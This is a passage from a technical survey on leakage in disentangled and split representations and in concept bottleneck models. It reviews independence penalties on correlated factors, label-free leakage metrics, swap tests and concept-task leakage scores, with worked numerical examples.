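where the entropy $H$ measures how much a code varies. Louiset, Duchesnay and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Common from Salient Patterns with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that a model can reduce this quantity just by reducing $H(s)$ and $H(r)$. In the extreme case, both codes are constant, so they are perfectly independent and contain nothing.

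They demonstrate the problem with two sets of photographs, one of which has handwritten digits overlaid. Each image is labelled only with the set it belongs to. One subspace should hold what is specific to the images with digits, and the other, which serves as the residual, should hold the object in the photograph. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier given only the residual code. There are ten digits and ten kinds of object, so chance accuracy is 10% for both.

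| Penalty | Digit (should be 10%) | Object (should be 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 42.0 |
| Upper bound on mutual information (vCLUB, symmetric) | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Total correlation, estimated by a discriminator | 68.6 | 24.2 |
| Matching the residual codes of the two sets | 21.2 | 62.2 |
| Maximising the joint entropy $H(s,r)$ | 11.0 | 73.2 |

The vCLUB penalty removed most of the digit information, but it also removed almost all the object information. Someone who checked only for leakage would have called this a success. Louiset and colleagues' own method, in the last row, increases $H(s,r)$ while other terms keep $H(s)$ and $H(r)$ high, so the codes can't become independent by losing all their information.

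The same change also reduced leakage into the supervised subspace. On photographs of celebrities with and without hats or glasses, the code for the accessories predicted the person's sex with 98% accuracy without the penalty and 63% with it (chance is 50%). Sex was not labelled in training. Louiset and colleagues chose the best-performing settings for each experiment, so the figures may be optimistic. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee recovery of the true factors.

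Even an exact measurement of zero dependence wouldn't prove separation, because the mirrored viewpoint and the exchanged car length both have independent codes.

### Ordering the coordinates instead of splitting them

A fixed split requires someone to decide in advance how many coordinates belong to the labels. Buenfil and Lila (2026), in *A Correlation Analysis Approach to Finding Interpretable Latent Representations*, avoid this decision. Their method, PLiCCA, takes complex data $x$, such as brain scans, and a list of auxiliary variables $a$, such as age and test scores. It looks for code coordinates $g_i(x)$ and weighted sums $\theta_i^\top a$ that maximise

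$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[g_i(x)\;\theta_i^\top a\big]^2.$$

The coordinates must have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with one another, and a decoder must be able to reconstruct $x$ approximately from them. PLiCCA then sorts the coordinates by their correlation with the auxiliary variables. The most correlated coordinates are the easiest to interpret, and the least correlated act as the residual.

Maximising this directly is difficult, so Buenfil and Lila prove that it is equivalent to a regression problem, which they solve approximately with a conditional VAE. The VAE predicts its code from a weighted sum of the auxiliary variables, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. A final linear step decorrelates and orders the coordinates. They applied the method to scans of 700 people, with 150 auxiliary variables per person. The top coordinate appeared to match a pattern from earlier research,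 which links brain connectivity to traits and behaviour ranging from positive to negative.

Unlike a fixed split, the ordering makes contamination visible. If a coordinate has a correlation of 0.6 with its weighted sum, that sum linearly accounts for only 36% of the coordinate's variance, and some of the rest may come from unlabelled factors. But PLiCCA doesn't remove those factors. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, and a coordinate low in the ordering can still depend nonlinearly on an auxiliary variable. If the auxiliary variables have no association with the data, the method becomes an ordinary unsupervised VAE, with no guarantee of separating anything.

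### Why independence is the wrong target for correlated factors

Suppose that sports cars and vans are equally common, but photographers shoot 80% of the sports cars from the front and 80% of the vans from the side. If the codes are independent, $r$ has the same distribution for both types. To match the data, 80% of the values of $r$ must produce a front view when combined with "sports car", but only 20% when combined with "van". So at least 60% of the values must produce a front view of the sports car and a side view of the van. In any model that fits the data with independent codes, changing the type while keeping $r$ fixed therefore also changes the view at least 60% of the time.

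The encoder has the same problem. Suppose the residual code $r$ depends only on the viewpoint, and takes a certain value with probability $a$ for front views and $b$ for side views. It then takes that value with probability $0.8a+0.2b$ among sports cars and $0.2a+0.8b$ among vans. These are equal only if $a=b$, and if that holds for every value, $r$ carries no information about the viewpoint. A residual code that is independent of the type of car must therefore either carry no information about the viewpoint or encode it differently for sports cars and vans.

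A capacity limit causes a similar distortion. One possible code $r$ records whether the viewing angle is usual for that type of car, which is enough to reconstruct the viewpoint once the type is known. If its values are 0 and 1, its variance is 0.16, whereas a code that records the viewpoint itself has a variance of 0.25. A penalty on squared size therefore favours the first code, but with that code, changing the type while keeping $r$ fixed always changes the viewpoint too.

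*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves in general that if two factors are dependent and their codes are independent, at least one code can't fully determine its factor. If each code did fully determine its factor, the codes would be at least as dependent as the factors are.

DisUnknown shows this in a trained network. Xiang and colleagues left the floor colour unlabelled and kept only the Shapes3D images in which the floor and wall colours were at most one step apart on a circle of ten hues, so each wall colour occurred with only three floor colours. The residual code formed three clusters, and for any given wall colour, each of the three floor colours had its own cluster. The code was independent of the wall colour, as the adversarial penalty requires, but it no longer represented the floor colour. Because of the reference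 ambiguity, it need not represent the difference between the two colours either, since the order of the clusters can vary with the wall colour.

*The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* works out the cost for linear codes when every factor has a label. It proves that requiring uncorrelated codes can never increase their total correlation with their own factors, and usually reduces it, and it gives formulas for the best codes under several requirements. Applied to two factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, and to a representation that contains both exactly, the formulas give these correlations:

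| Requirement | Code and its own factor | Code and the other factor | Between the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Halfway to uncorrelated codes | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated codes | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No correlation with the other factor | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

The codes in the top row are correct, since each equals its factor. With uncorrelated codes, the code for the first factor is $1.49z_1 - 0.75z_2$, so it changes when only the second factor does. The first code in the bottom row, $(z_1 - 0.8z_2)/0.6$, depends on the second factor even more, although that row may sound like the cleanest separation. Correlation can be low because a code subtracts the other factor.

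### What happens to VAEs on correlated data

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) ran the largest experiment on this problem in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They began by proving that a VAE with an independent prior can't match correlated data perfectly unless its code mixes the factors. Separated codes therefore fit correlated data worse than mixed ones do, whereas they are one of many equally good solutions when the factors are independent.

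Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 used no labels or paired data and covered the same six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. In each dataset they correlated one pair of factors, left the others independent, and scored how hard each pair was to separate in the code. For object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, the score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the median for the other pairs stayed near 0.09. The increases on two other datasets were smaller, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

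In the Shapes3D models trained with size and angle strongly correlated, one coordinate typically followed the main trend, in which the two increase together, and another described departures from it. Standard scores didn't reveal this mixing because they average over all the factors, and most pairs were still well separated.

One model with mixed codes could still reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had essentially no chance of appearing in training. Good reconstruction of unusual examples is therefore not evidence that the factors have separate codes.

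### Remedies for correlated factors

Funke and colleagues replace independence with conditional independence, so the codes may be related through the labels but not in any other way. To enforce this, they take examples with the same value of one label and shuffle the codes for the other factors among them. They train a discriminator to distinguish the shuffled combinations from the real ones, and train the encoder to make the discriminator fail.

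The table compares the options on two factors with a correlation of 0.8. The model receives noisy measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the factors, has labels for both, and must predict each from a separate code. For each option, the table gives the code for the first factor, up to scale, and the share of variance that the predictions explain.

| Training objective | Code for the first factor | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data |
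|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $0.81x_1 + 0.14x_2$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independence | $1.07x_1 - 0.46x_2$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditional independence | $x_1$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With labels alone, the code uses a little of $x_2$ to compensate for the noise in $x_1$. This stops helping when the correlation disappears. The independence penalty makes the contribution from $x_2$ about three times as large and reverses its sign. Conditional independence removes it but lowers performance on the correlated data by one percentage point. On photographs of faces in which most of the men smiled and most of the women didn't, a model trained in the ordinary way misclassified 49% of the men who weren't smiling, compared with 25% for a model trained with conditional independence.

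These experiments rely on labels for the factors that the penalty separates. In a split model, we can condition only on the labelled factor, so the penalty can't keep the car type out of $r$. If $s$ is the car type itself, it doesn't vary among cars of the same type, so the conditional penalty is zero whatever $r$ contains, including a full copy of the type. A capacity limit would discourage the copy, but it would also favour the code for unusual angles. If $s$ has room for more than the label, the penalty helps keep the viewpoint out of $s$, provided that $r$ contains the viewpoint.

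Conditioning can also remove information that belongs in the supervised code. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) considers labels that cover several distinct groups, called modes. For example, "walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and some people stroll more than others, so the type of walk is correlated with the person within that label. If the codes for activity and person must be independent within the label, at least one of them has to lose information. Losing the type of walk from the activity code is harmful because a brisk walk is easy to confuse with running.

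Their method, CoDID, clusters the activity codes to look for the modes, then applies the penalty within each cluster. This can make matters worse if a cluster mixes two modes. Suppose a cluster holds equal numbers of strolls and brisk walks, and one person accounts for 25% of the strolls and 75% of the brisk walks. Shuffling the codes would make that person equally common in both. CoDID therefore learns weights for the shuffled examples that restore the original proportions, ideally 0.5 for this person's strolls and 1.5 for their brisk walks. It also uses the weights to decide which clusters to split.

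In the newest comparison on correlated factors, CoDID's accuracy was on average 7.8% higher than the best rival's across seven datasets. The test data had different correlations from the training data or were unfamiliar in other ways. The tests measured how well the codes predict labelled attributes, but a code can predict those well and still contain unlabelled attributes.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards codes whose parts can be recombined into valid images, without relying on labels or independence. A standard separation score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of factors in Shapes3D were correlated. That is encouraging, but each figure comes from only three runs. The score also averages over all the factors, which Träuble and colleagues found can hide a mixed pair.

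Some conditions on the generator also avoid the conflict, since Simon and colleagues and Matthes and colleagues prove their results without requiring independent factors.

Träuble and colleagues tested two repairs for mixed codes. The simpler one uses a few labels after training to find the two mixed coordinates and replace them with predictions of the factors. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 under a weaker one. But the method needs labels for both factors, so it can't separate a labelled factor from an unlabelled one.

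The other fix is to train on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without recording which one. The pairs preserved the correlation, so when one of the correlated factors changed, it usually changed only slightly. Even so, the models separated the factors much better at every strength of correlation, and often perfectly. Locatello and colleagues' proof for such pairs assumes independent factors, so it doesn't explain this result. For a correlated factor without labels, such pairs are more promising than any of the penalties, but someone has to collect them.

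## How can leakage be measured when the leaking attribute has no label?

The usual way to look for leakage is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression model that predicts an attribute from a code. If a probe can predict the viewpoint from the supervised subspace, the viewpoint may have leaked there. But training a probe requires examples labelled with that attribute, and unlabelled attributes are the most likely to leak unnoticed.

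Some recent scores only appear to avoid this problem. *GDLAM* (2026), which learns codes for robot movements, describes its scores as label-free, but they compare the codes with seven known factors and leave out only which part of the code should match which factor. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes an index that needs no true factors, but calls it a "non-causal proxy" for separation. *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (2025) estimates how much information each part of a code holds, but this estimate requires access to the process that generated the data.

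Measuring leakage of an unlabelled attribute requires some information about that attribute. This can come from labels held back from training, pairs of examples, or a judge that looks at decoded images.

### Probing for an attribute withheld from training

A researcher can take an attribute that has labels, hide them during training, and use them only to probe which parts of the representation encode the attribute. Su and colleagues did this with the diagnosis in the breast cancer data, and Louiset and colleagues did it with sex in the celebrity photographs.

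Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the earlier example, where photographers usually shoot sports cars from the front and vans from the side, the car type alone predicts the viewpoint with 80% accuracy. A supervised code with no leakage can therefore reach 80%, and only higher accuracy suggests leakage. To remove this effect, the probe can simply be trained and tested separately within each car type, where the type can't help predict the viewpoint.

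A probe can also be too simple to detect a leak. In the exchanged-length example, camera height leaks into the supervised code, and a nonlinear probe would detect it but a linear one would not.

With few examples, the opposite error becomes likely. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built codes by hand, so that they knew the right answer, and checked whether common scores gave it. One of these scores, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each factor with a coordinate that correlates with it and averages the correlations. If the code is pure noise with $m$ coordinates and there are $n$ examples, the best match for a factor still has a correlation of roughly

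$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

Pure noise scored 0.83 in one setting. Joshi and colleagues warn against this score whenever the ratio of coordinates to examples, $m/n$, is above about 0.1, but their formula suggests that the number of examples matters more than the ratio. The formula gives 0.18 for 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples, but 0.57 for five coordinates and ten examples. They also recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to the real encoder's, which works in both cases. The share of held-out variance that a regression explains stayed near zero for random codes in all their tests, so it is a safer choice for a probe.

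### Comparing the information in the two subspaces

The mutual information gap compares how much information different parts of a code contain about a factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes the standard version, which takes the gap between the two most informative coordinates, divides it by the factor's entropy and averages the result over factors. This version doesn't suit a split representation, because if the residual subspace stores the viewpoint equally well in two coordinates, the gap is zero even though nothing has leaked.

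Slavutsky and colleagues compare whole subspaces instead. For a label $y$, the score is

$$\frac{I(y;s) - I(y;r)}{H(y)}.$$

A low value can mean that the label has leaked into the residual subspace $r$, or that the supervised subspace $s$ never encoded it. We can test for leakage in the other direction by using a withheld attribute $t$ and swapping the subspaces, which gives $[I(t;r) - I(t;s)]/H(t)$.

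Correlation between the factors lowers this score even when the codes are perfect. In the example with sports cars and vans, the type carries 0.28 bits of information about the viewpoint, whose entropy is 1 bit, so perfect codes score 0.72. Because the score is a difference, different pairs of terms can also give the same value. A score of 0.7 could mean 0.7 bits in $r$ and none in $s$, or 0.9 bits in $r$ and 0.2 in $s$, so it is better to report both terms.

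Mutual information is also hard to estimate for continuous codes. Slavutsky and colleagues got different absolute values from two estimators, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The score is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for measuring how much a model leaks.

### Scores that need only paired data

Shu and colleagues turn consistency into a score that needs pairs of examples but no attribute values. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two photographs of the same car, and let $x''$ be an unrelated photograph. For the supervised code, the score is

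$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(x)-s(x')\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(x)-s(x'')\rVert^2}.$$

The consistency score for $s$ equals 1 if $s$ changes only when the car does. By the complement rule, the restrictiveness score for $s$ is the consistency score for $r$, computed on pairs that differ only in the car.

This test can detect a leaking attribute that nobody has named. If two photographs of a van differ in viewpoint, weather and camera model, leakage of any of these lowers the score. An attribute both photographs share, such as the van's paint colour, doesn't affect the score.

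The scale of the coordinates can hide a leak. Suppose that viewpoint $v$ and car type $c$ are independent, that each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the residual code is $(10v,\, c)$. The average squared difference between codes is 0.5 for pairs of photographs that share a viewpoint and 50.5 for unrelated pairs. The consistency score is 0.99, even though the second coordinate is the car type. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before computing the score would lower it to 0.5.

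Correlation between the factors inflates the scores of bad codes. Suppose a residual code contains only the type, and type and viewpoint are related as in the 80% example. Two random photographs with the same viewpoint show different types 32% of the time, against 50% for unrelated photographs. The code therefore scores 0.36 for consistency with the viewpoint, although its only information about the viewpoint is what the type implies. Choosing the pairs so that each viewpoint appears equally often with both types would reduce the score to zero.

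### Why independent subspaces can fail a swap test

A swap test combines the supervised code of one input with the residual code of another, decodes the result, and checks whether each factor came from the right input. Szabó and colleagues describe a mirrored viewpoint, and a small version of it can be checked by hand. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of four kinds of photograph, and the supervised code is the car type.

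| Photograph | Supervised code | Correct residual code | Flipped residual code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van from the left | van | 0 | 0 |
| Van from the right | van | 1 | 1 |
| Hatchback from the left | hatchback | 0 | 1 |
| Hatchback from the right | hatchback | 1 | 0 |

With the flipped code, every combination of type and residual value is equally common, so the two subspaces are exactly independent. But when the residual code 0 from the van seen from the left is combined with "hatchback", the flipped decoder produces a hatchback seen from the right, so swapping the type also changes the viewpoint.

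| Test | Correct code | Flipped code |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between the subspaces | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe for type, from $r$ | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a probe for viewpoint, from $s$ | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a probe for viewpoint, from $r$ | 100% | 50% |
| Consistency score of $r$ | 1 | 0 |
| Correct type after a swap between types | 100% | 100% |
| Correct viewpoint after a swap between types | 100% | 0% |

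The independence measure and both probes for information in the wrong subspace give the same results for the two codes. The tests that distinguish them require viewpoint labels, pairs that share a viewpoint, or someone to look at the swapped images. If half of all swaps are between cars of the same type, the overall accuracy is 50%, so accuracy on swaps between types must be reported separately.

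With more than two angles, a probe on $r$ can partly recover a mirrored viewpoint, so its accuracy may look fairly good. A stricter test is to train the probe on vans and apply it to hatchbacks. The probe would then assign the opposite angle to every hatchback.

Swaps can't replace probes, because they miss any leak that the decoder ignores.

### Who judges the swapped images

The swap needs a judge that can recognise the attribute independently of the model, such as a person or a classifier trained on the withheld labels. Comparing the residual code before and after the swap isn't enough, because a mirrored code passes that check.

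When there are no labels, *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) creates them with a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images. The vision-language model first describes how pairs of videos differ, and a language model groups the descriptions into attributes. The vision-language model then labels each video for these attributes, including the videos produced by swaps. This can reveal attributes that nobody thought to label, but the procedure discards attributes that come up rarely, so it could miss an unusual leak.

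On two sets of simple synthetic videos, this judge's ranking of the methods was almost identical to the ranking based on the true labels. On real videos of people talking, Barami and colleagues compared its answers with human labels for 100 samples. The answers matched the labels for sex every time, for background 92% of the time, for lighting 72% and for shirt colour 63%.

The judge's 72% accuracy is too low to detect small leaks. If lighting had two values and the judge's mistakes were independent, it would give the same answer for two equally lit videos only 60% of the time, so a perfect model would seem to change the lighting in 40% of swaps. To correct for this, we can run the judge on ordinary reconstructions, where nothing was swapped, and count how often its answer changes. Newer vision-language models may also make fewer mistakes.

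Swap scores and code-based scores can disagree. In the same benchmark, a method called SKD ranked second of six for swapping several factors but last for modularity, which measures whether each part of the code relates to only one factor. However, the second-place and sixth-place swap scores differed by only 0.03, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks from the ranks.

### Distances between subspaces

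The Grassmann distance that Su and colleagues report needs no labels for the attribute that leaks. It is

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2},$$

where the $\theta$ are the principal angles between the two codes and $k$ is the smaller number of dimensions. When each code is a single number, there is one angle, and its cosine is the size of the correlation between them.

A large distance doesn't rule out leakage. In the earlier linear example, the two scores are uncorrelated both in the clean pair and in the pair where most of the supervised score's variance comes from the unlabelled factor. Both pairs therefore have the largest possible distance, $\pi/2$.

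The distance doesn't show whether a subspace contains what it should, either. In the malaria data, supervised PCA and the VAE with an independence penalty had similar distances (3.77 and 3.60), but of the two, only supervised PCA separated infected from uninfected cells in its infection subspace. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that the factors are separate, although a small one can indicate that two subspaces overlap.

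### How many labels it takes to choose a model

Most of these tests need some labels, so it matters how few are enough. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of simple images. In one part of the study, they trained 23,040 VAEs without labels, then used 100 or 1,000 labelled images to choose among them. A hundred labels covered 0.01% to 0.5% of the images, depending on the dataset.

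The mutual information gap on 100 labelled images generally ranked the models much as the scores on 10,000 test images did. So did DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. Selecting models by these scores still worked when the labels had at most five values per factor or when each label had a 10% chance of being random. Using the labels for both training and selection gave better results than using them only for selection.

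When only two randomly chosen factors had labels, which is the case closest to a split representation, the ranking was less accurate but still useful. This doesn't show that the unlabelled factors were well separated in the chosen model, because the test scores average over all the factors and can hide one badly mixed pair. The factors in the 2019 study were also independent, which real attributes often aren't.

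Joshi and colleagues add a more basic concern, that the scores themselves can be wrong. With strongly correlated factors, the mean correlation coefficient reached 0.97 for a code that mixed them. The DCI score of another mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10, although the factors were no better separated. The encoders were artificial and the tests didn't cover discrete factors, so trained models may behave differently. If a bias affects all candidate models equally, it does little harm when picking the best one, but it matters much more when the score is used to claim that a model doesn't leak.

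### Why agreement between training runs isn't enough

Another check that needs no labels is to train the model several times and see whether the codes agree. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. Let $f$ and $f'$ be any two encoders that achieve the best possible training loss, and let $u$ be the true factors. Statistical identifiability requires that

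$$\lVert f - h\circ f'\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for some harmless change $h$, such as reordering the coordinates. Structural identifiability requires that $\lVert h\circ f - u\rVert \le \varepsilon$. In other words, statistical identifiability means that the runs agree with each other, and structural identifiability means that they agree with the truth.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because codes that are all close to the truth are close to one another. The reverse doesn't hold. In the linear example, supervised PCA finds the same direction on every run, apart from its sign, but that direction is wrong because it mostly measures the unlabelled factor.

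In their theorem, Nelson and colleagues get from one property to the other by assuming that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the data roughly preserves small distances, and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. Comparing models trained with different random seeds can't confirm the first two assumptions.

The measured mismatch also depends on the choice of $h$. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The average mismatch was 0.38 of the diameter of the code space when they could only reorder coordinates and flip signs, and 0.21 when they could also rotate the code. A rotation can mix the supervised and residual subspaces, so agreement up to a rotation of the whole code gives no information about the split. A comparison of split models has to match $s$ with $s$ and $r$ with $r$.

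Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. Suppose one run learns the correct viewpoint code and another learns a code that is flipped for hatchbacks. The two residual codes are then equal for vans but reversed for hatchbacks. If matching the residual codes of two runs takes a different map for each car type, at least one of the runs must leak. This test needs type labels but no viewpoint labels. It can't detect the leak if every run flips the same type.

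### A protocol with a withheld label

Since each test misses some leaks, a reasonable protocol combines them:

1. Choose an attribute with known labels and withhold them from training, tuning and model selection. The attribute should have a large effect on the data and affect some of the same measurements as the labelled factors, since that is when supervised PCA leaks most. In the malaria data, technical batch would be a good candidate.
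2. Train the model with several random seeds. Include a random encoder as a baseline.
3. Probe both subspaces on held-out examples, with a linear and a nonlinear probe. Test whether $s$ predicts the withheld attribute within each label value, and whether $r$ predicts the label beyond what the withheld attribute implies. Also train a probe for the withheld attribute on $r$ with one label value and test it on another.
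4. Swap the supervised codes of examples with different labels. Use a classifier trained on real examples to check that the label changes and the withheld attribute doesn't, and compare the error rate with that for ordinary reconstructions.
5. Report the results for every seed, including the worst, and check whether one map matches the residual codes of two seeds for all label values.

If the method fails on real data, that is strong evidence against it, provided that the probes and the judge work. Passing shows only that these trained models kept this attribute separate on this kind of data, as far as the tests can detect. If 300 independent swaps in one model all succeed, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. But if all ten seeds pass, as many as 26% of future runs could still fail, at the same confidence level.

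Passing this test doesn't show that the training objective identifies the factors, since the choice of networks may have led training to a good solution. It also doesn't cover attributes that nobody has labels for, which may have larger effects or be more closely tied to the labelled factors. Withholding each known label in turn would show how much the result depends on which attribute is withheld. A final model trained on all the labels is a different model from the ones that passed, and its leakage of the remaining unlabelled attributes is still untested.

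## What happens in models built to be explained through named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Given a photograph of a bird, a concept encoder scores attributes such as "black wings" and "long beak". A second network, the head, predicts the species from these scores. The scores also serve as an explanation of the answer. An expert can replace a wrong score with the right value, which researchers call an intervention, and the head then computes a new answer.

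The concept scores are a supervised subspace with many labels. They explain the model's prediction only if they exclude unlabelled factors, because the prediction head uses whatever information the scores contain, named or not.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels from images, and the head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the head learns from the trained encoder's predictions instead. Joint training fits both networks at once by minimising $\lambda L_c + L_y$, where $L_c$ is the error on the concepts and $L_y$ the error on the answer. A soft model passes probabilities to the head, and a logit model passes unbounded scores. In the paper's terms, a hard model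 passes only yes-or-no values and uses independent training.

### How a concept score carries extra information

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept records.

To put numbers on this, suppose that half the tumours are high-grade, that half the cancers have spread regardless of grade, and that patients need a certain drug if either is true. Suppose also that the biopsy image contains some trace of the spread. Joint training could then produce these scores:

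| Grade | Has it spread? | Score for "high grade" | Needs the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.05 | No |
| Low | Yes | 0.15 | Yes |
| High | Either | 0.95 | Yes |

1. Rounding the score gives the correct grade for every patient, so the concept accuracy is 100%.
2. The head recommends the drug whenever the score is above 0.1, which is right for every patient. A head that knew only the true grade could be right for at most 75%, because half the low-grade patients need the drug.
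3. For a low-grade patient whose cancer has spread, the explanation shows a low score for "high grade" next to a recommendation to treat. The real reason doesn't appear.
4. A pathologist checks the slide, confirms that the grade is low and sets the score to 0. The head then withdraws its recommendation. A correct value has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

If we measure errors by cross-entropy, these scores raise the concept error by about 0.08 compared with perfect scores, but they can lower the answer error by up to 0.35. The leak therefore lowers the joint objective whenever $\lambda$ is below about 4.4. Moving every score ten times closer to 0 or 1 raises that limit to about 46. A heavier concept loss can shrink the gap between 0.05 and 0.15 without erasing the information, as long as the head can still distinguish the scores.

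### The early demonstrations and the case for rounding

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) traces such problems to the flexibility of soft scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) provides a clean test with two datasets whose concept labels carry no information about the answer. A model using soft scores still classified the examples accurately, which was possible only through leakage. When the concepts were rounded, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected.

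Rounding also discards uncertainty about a concept. To keep some of it, the method in the 2022 paper runs the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounds each prediction and averages the results. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 on the uninformative datasets and recovered on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts matters. The average is again a graded number, so it could leak information in principle, but it didn't in these tests.

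*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), describes rounding concept scores to yes or no as an ad hoc information bottleneck. A score can predict its concept accurately and still hold other information, but rounding limits it to at most one bit in total.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding is enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take, while Parisini and colleagues state that hard models have none by definition. Much of the disagreement depends on how the head is trained. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that rounded values can leak through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose one concept records which of two laboratories prepared the slide,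 and this is impossible to tell from the image. Any guess is right half the time, so the encoder can output "has spread" in that position without lowering concept accuracy. A head trained on the encoder's predictions will use this information, but one trained on the true labels won't, because the laboratory has nothing to do with the treatment.

Mahinpei and colleagues also examined models trained to keep their concept scores uncorrelated. Leakage persisted because one score could still encode several concepts. They recommend penalising mutual information instead, but note that a score can still mix concepts when the underlying concepts are independent, for the same reason that a rotated Gaussian code has independent coordinates.

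### Measuring concept leakage

Most recent measures compare the information in a learned concept with the information in its label. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept,

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the learned score, $c_i$ the true label and $y$ the answer. In the biopsy example, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true grade provides 0.31 bits about it and the leaky score provides all 0.81, so CTL is 0.62. A companion score for interconcept leakage, ICL, measures how much more information two learned concepts share than their labels do.

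Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use $I(y;\hat c\mid c)$, the information about the answer $y$ that the soft concepts add once the hard ones are known. When rounding $\hat c$ always gives $c$, this equals the numerator of CTL (here 0.5 bits) by the chain rule. The two measures differ when the encoder makes mistakes. If mistakes remove 0.2 bits of information about the answer and a leak adds 0.2 bits, CTL is zero. CTL can also miss a leak that appears only when several scores are read together.

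Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that perform almost identically. The last column gives the intervention score, which is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the model's accuracy after someone sets all its concepts to their true values.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
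| TabularToy | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

In the last row, the model predicts every concept and every answer correctly, but giving it the correct concept values reduces its accuracy by two-thirds.

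CTL and ICL both detected the difference within each pair. Across eight dataset settings, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, while that of an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also well above zero for hard models, even though Parisini and colleagues hold that there is nothing to detect in them.

The intervention score can miss leakage, though. In the biopsy example it is zero despite the leak, because the best possible head given the true grade also reaches only 75%. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that good results under intervention don't rule out leakage, although poor results prove it.

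*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two more direct tests. The first trains models on shuffled concept labels. A model whose predictions rely on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is an accuracy of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The hard model stayed at or near chance, as did the paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on one another. A stochastic concept bottleneck model reached 0.050, and a label-free model remained almost as accurate as with the true labels. The second test gives a trained model the true values of all its concepts. This improved every model except the label-free one, whose accuracy dropped sharply.

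Label-free models need little or no human labelling because they typically get their concepts from a language model and score them with a model trained on images and text. Parisini and colleagues had suspected that the scores would carry extra information from the image-text model. The 2026 results, from three training runs per model, support that suspicion for the label-free model tested.

### What makes the leak larger

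Parisini and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and found four causes.

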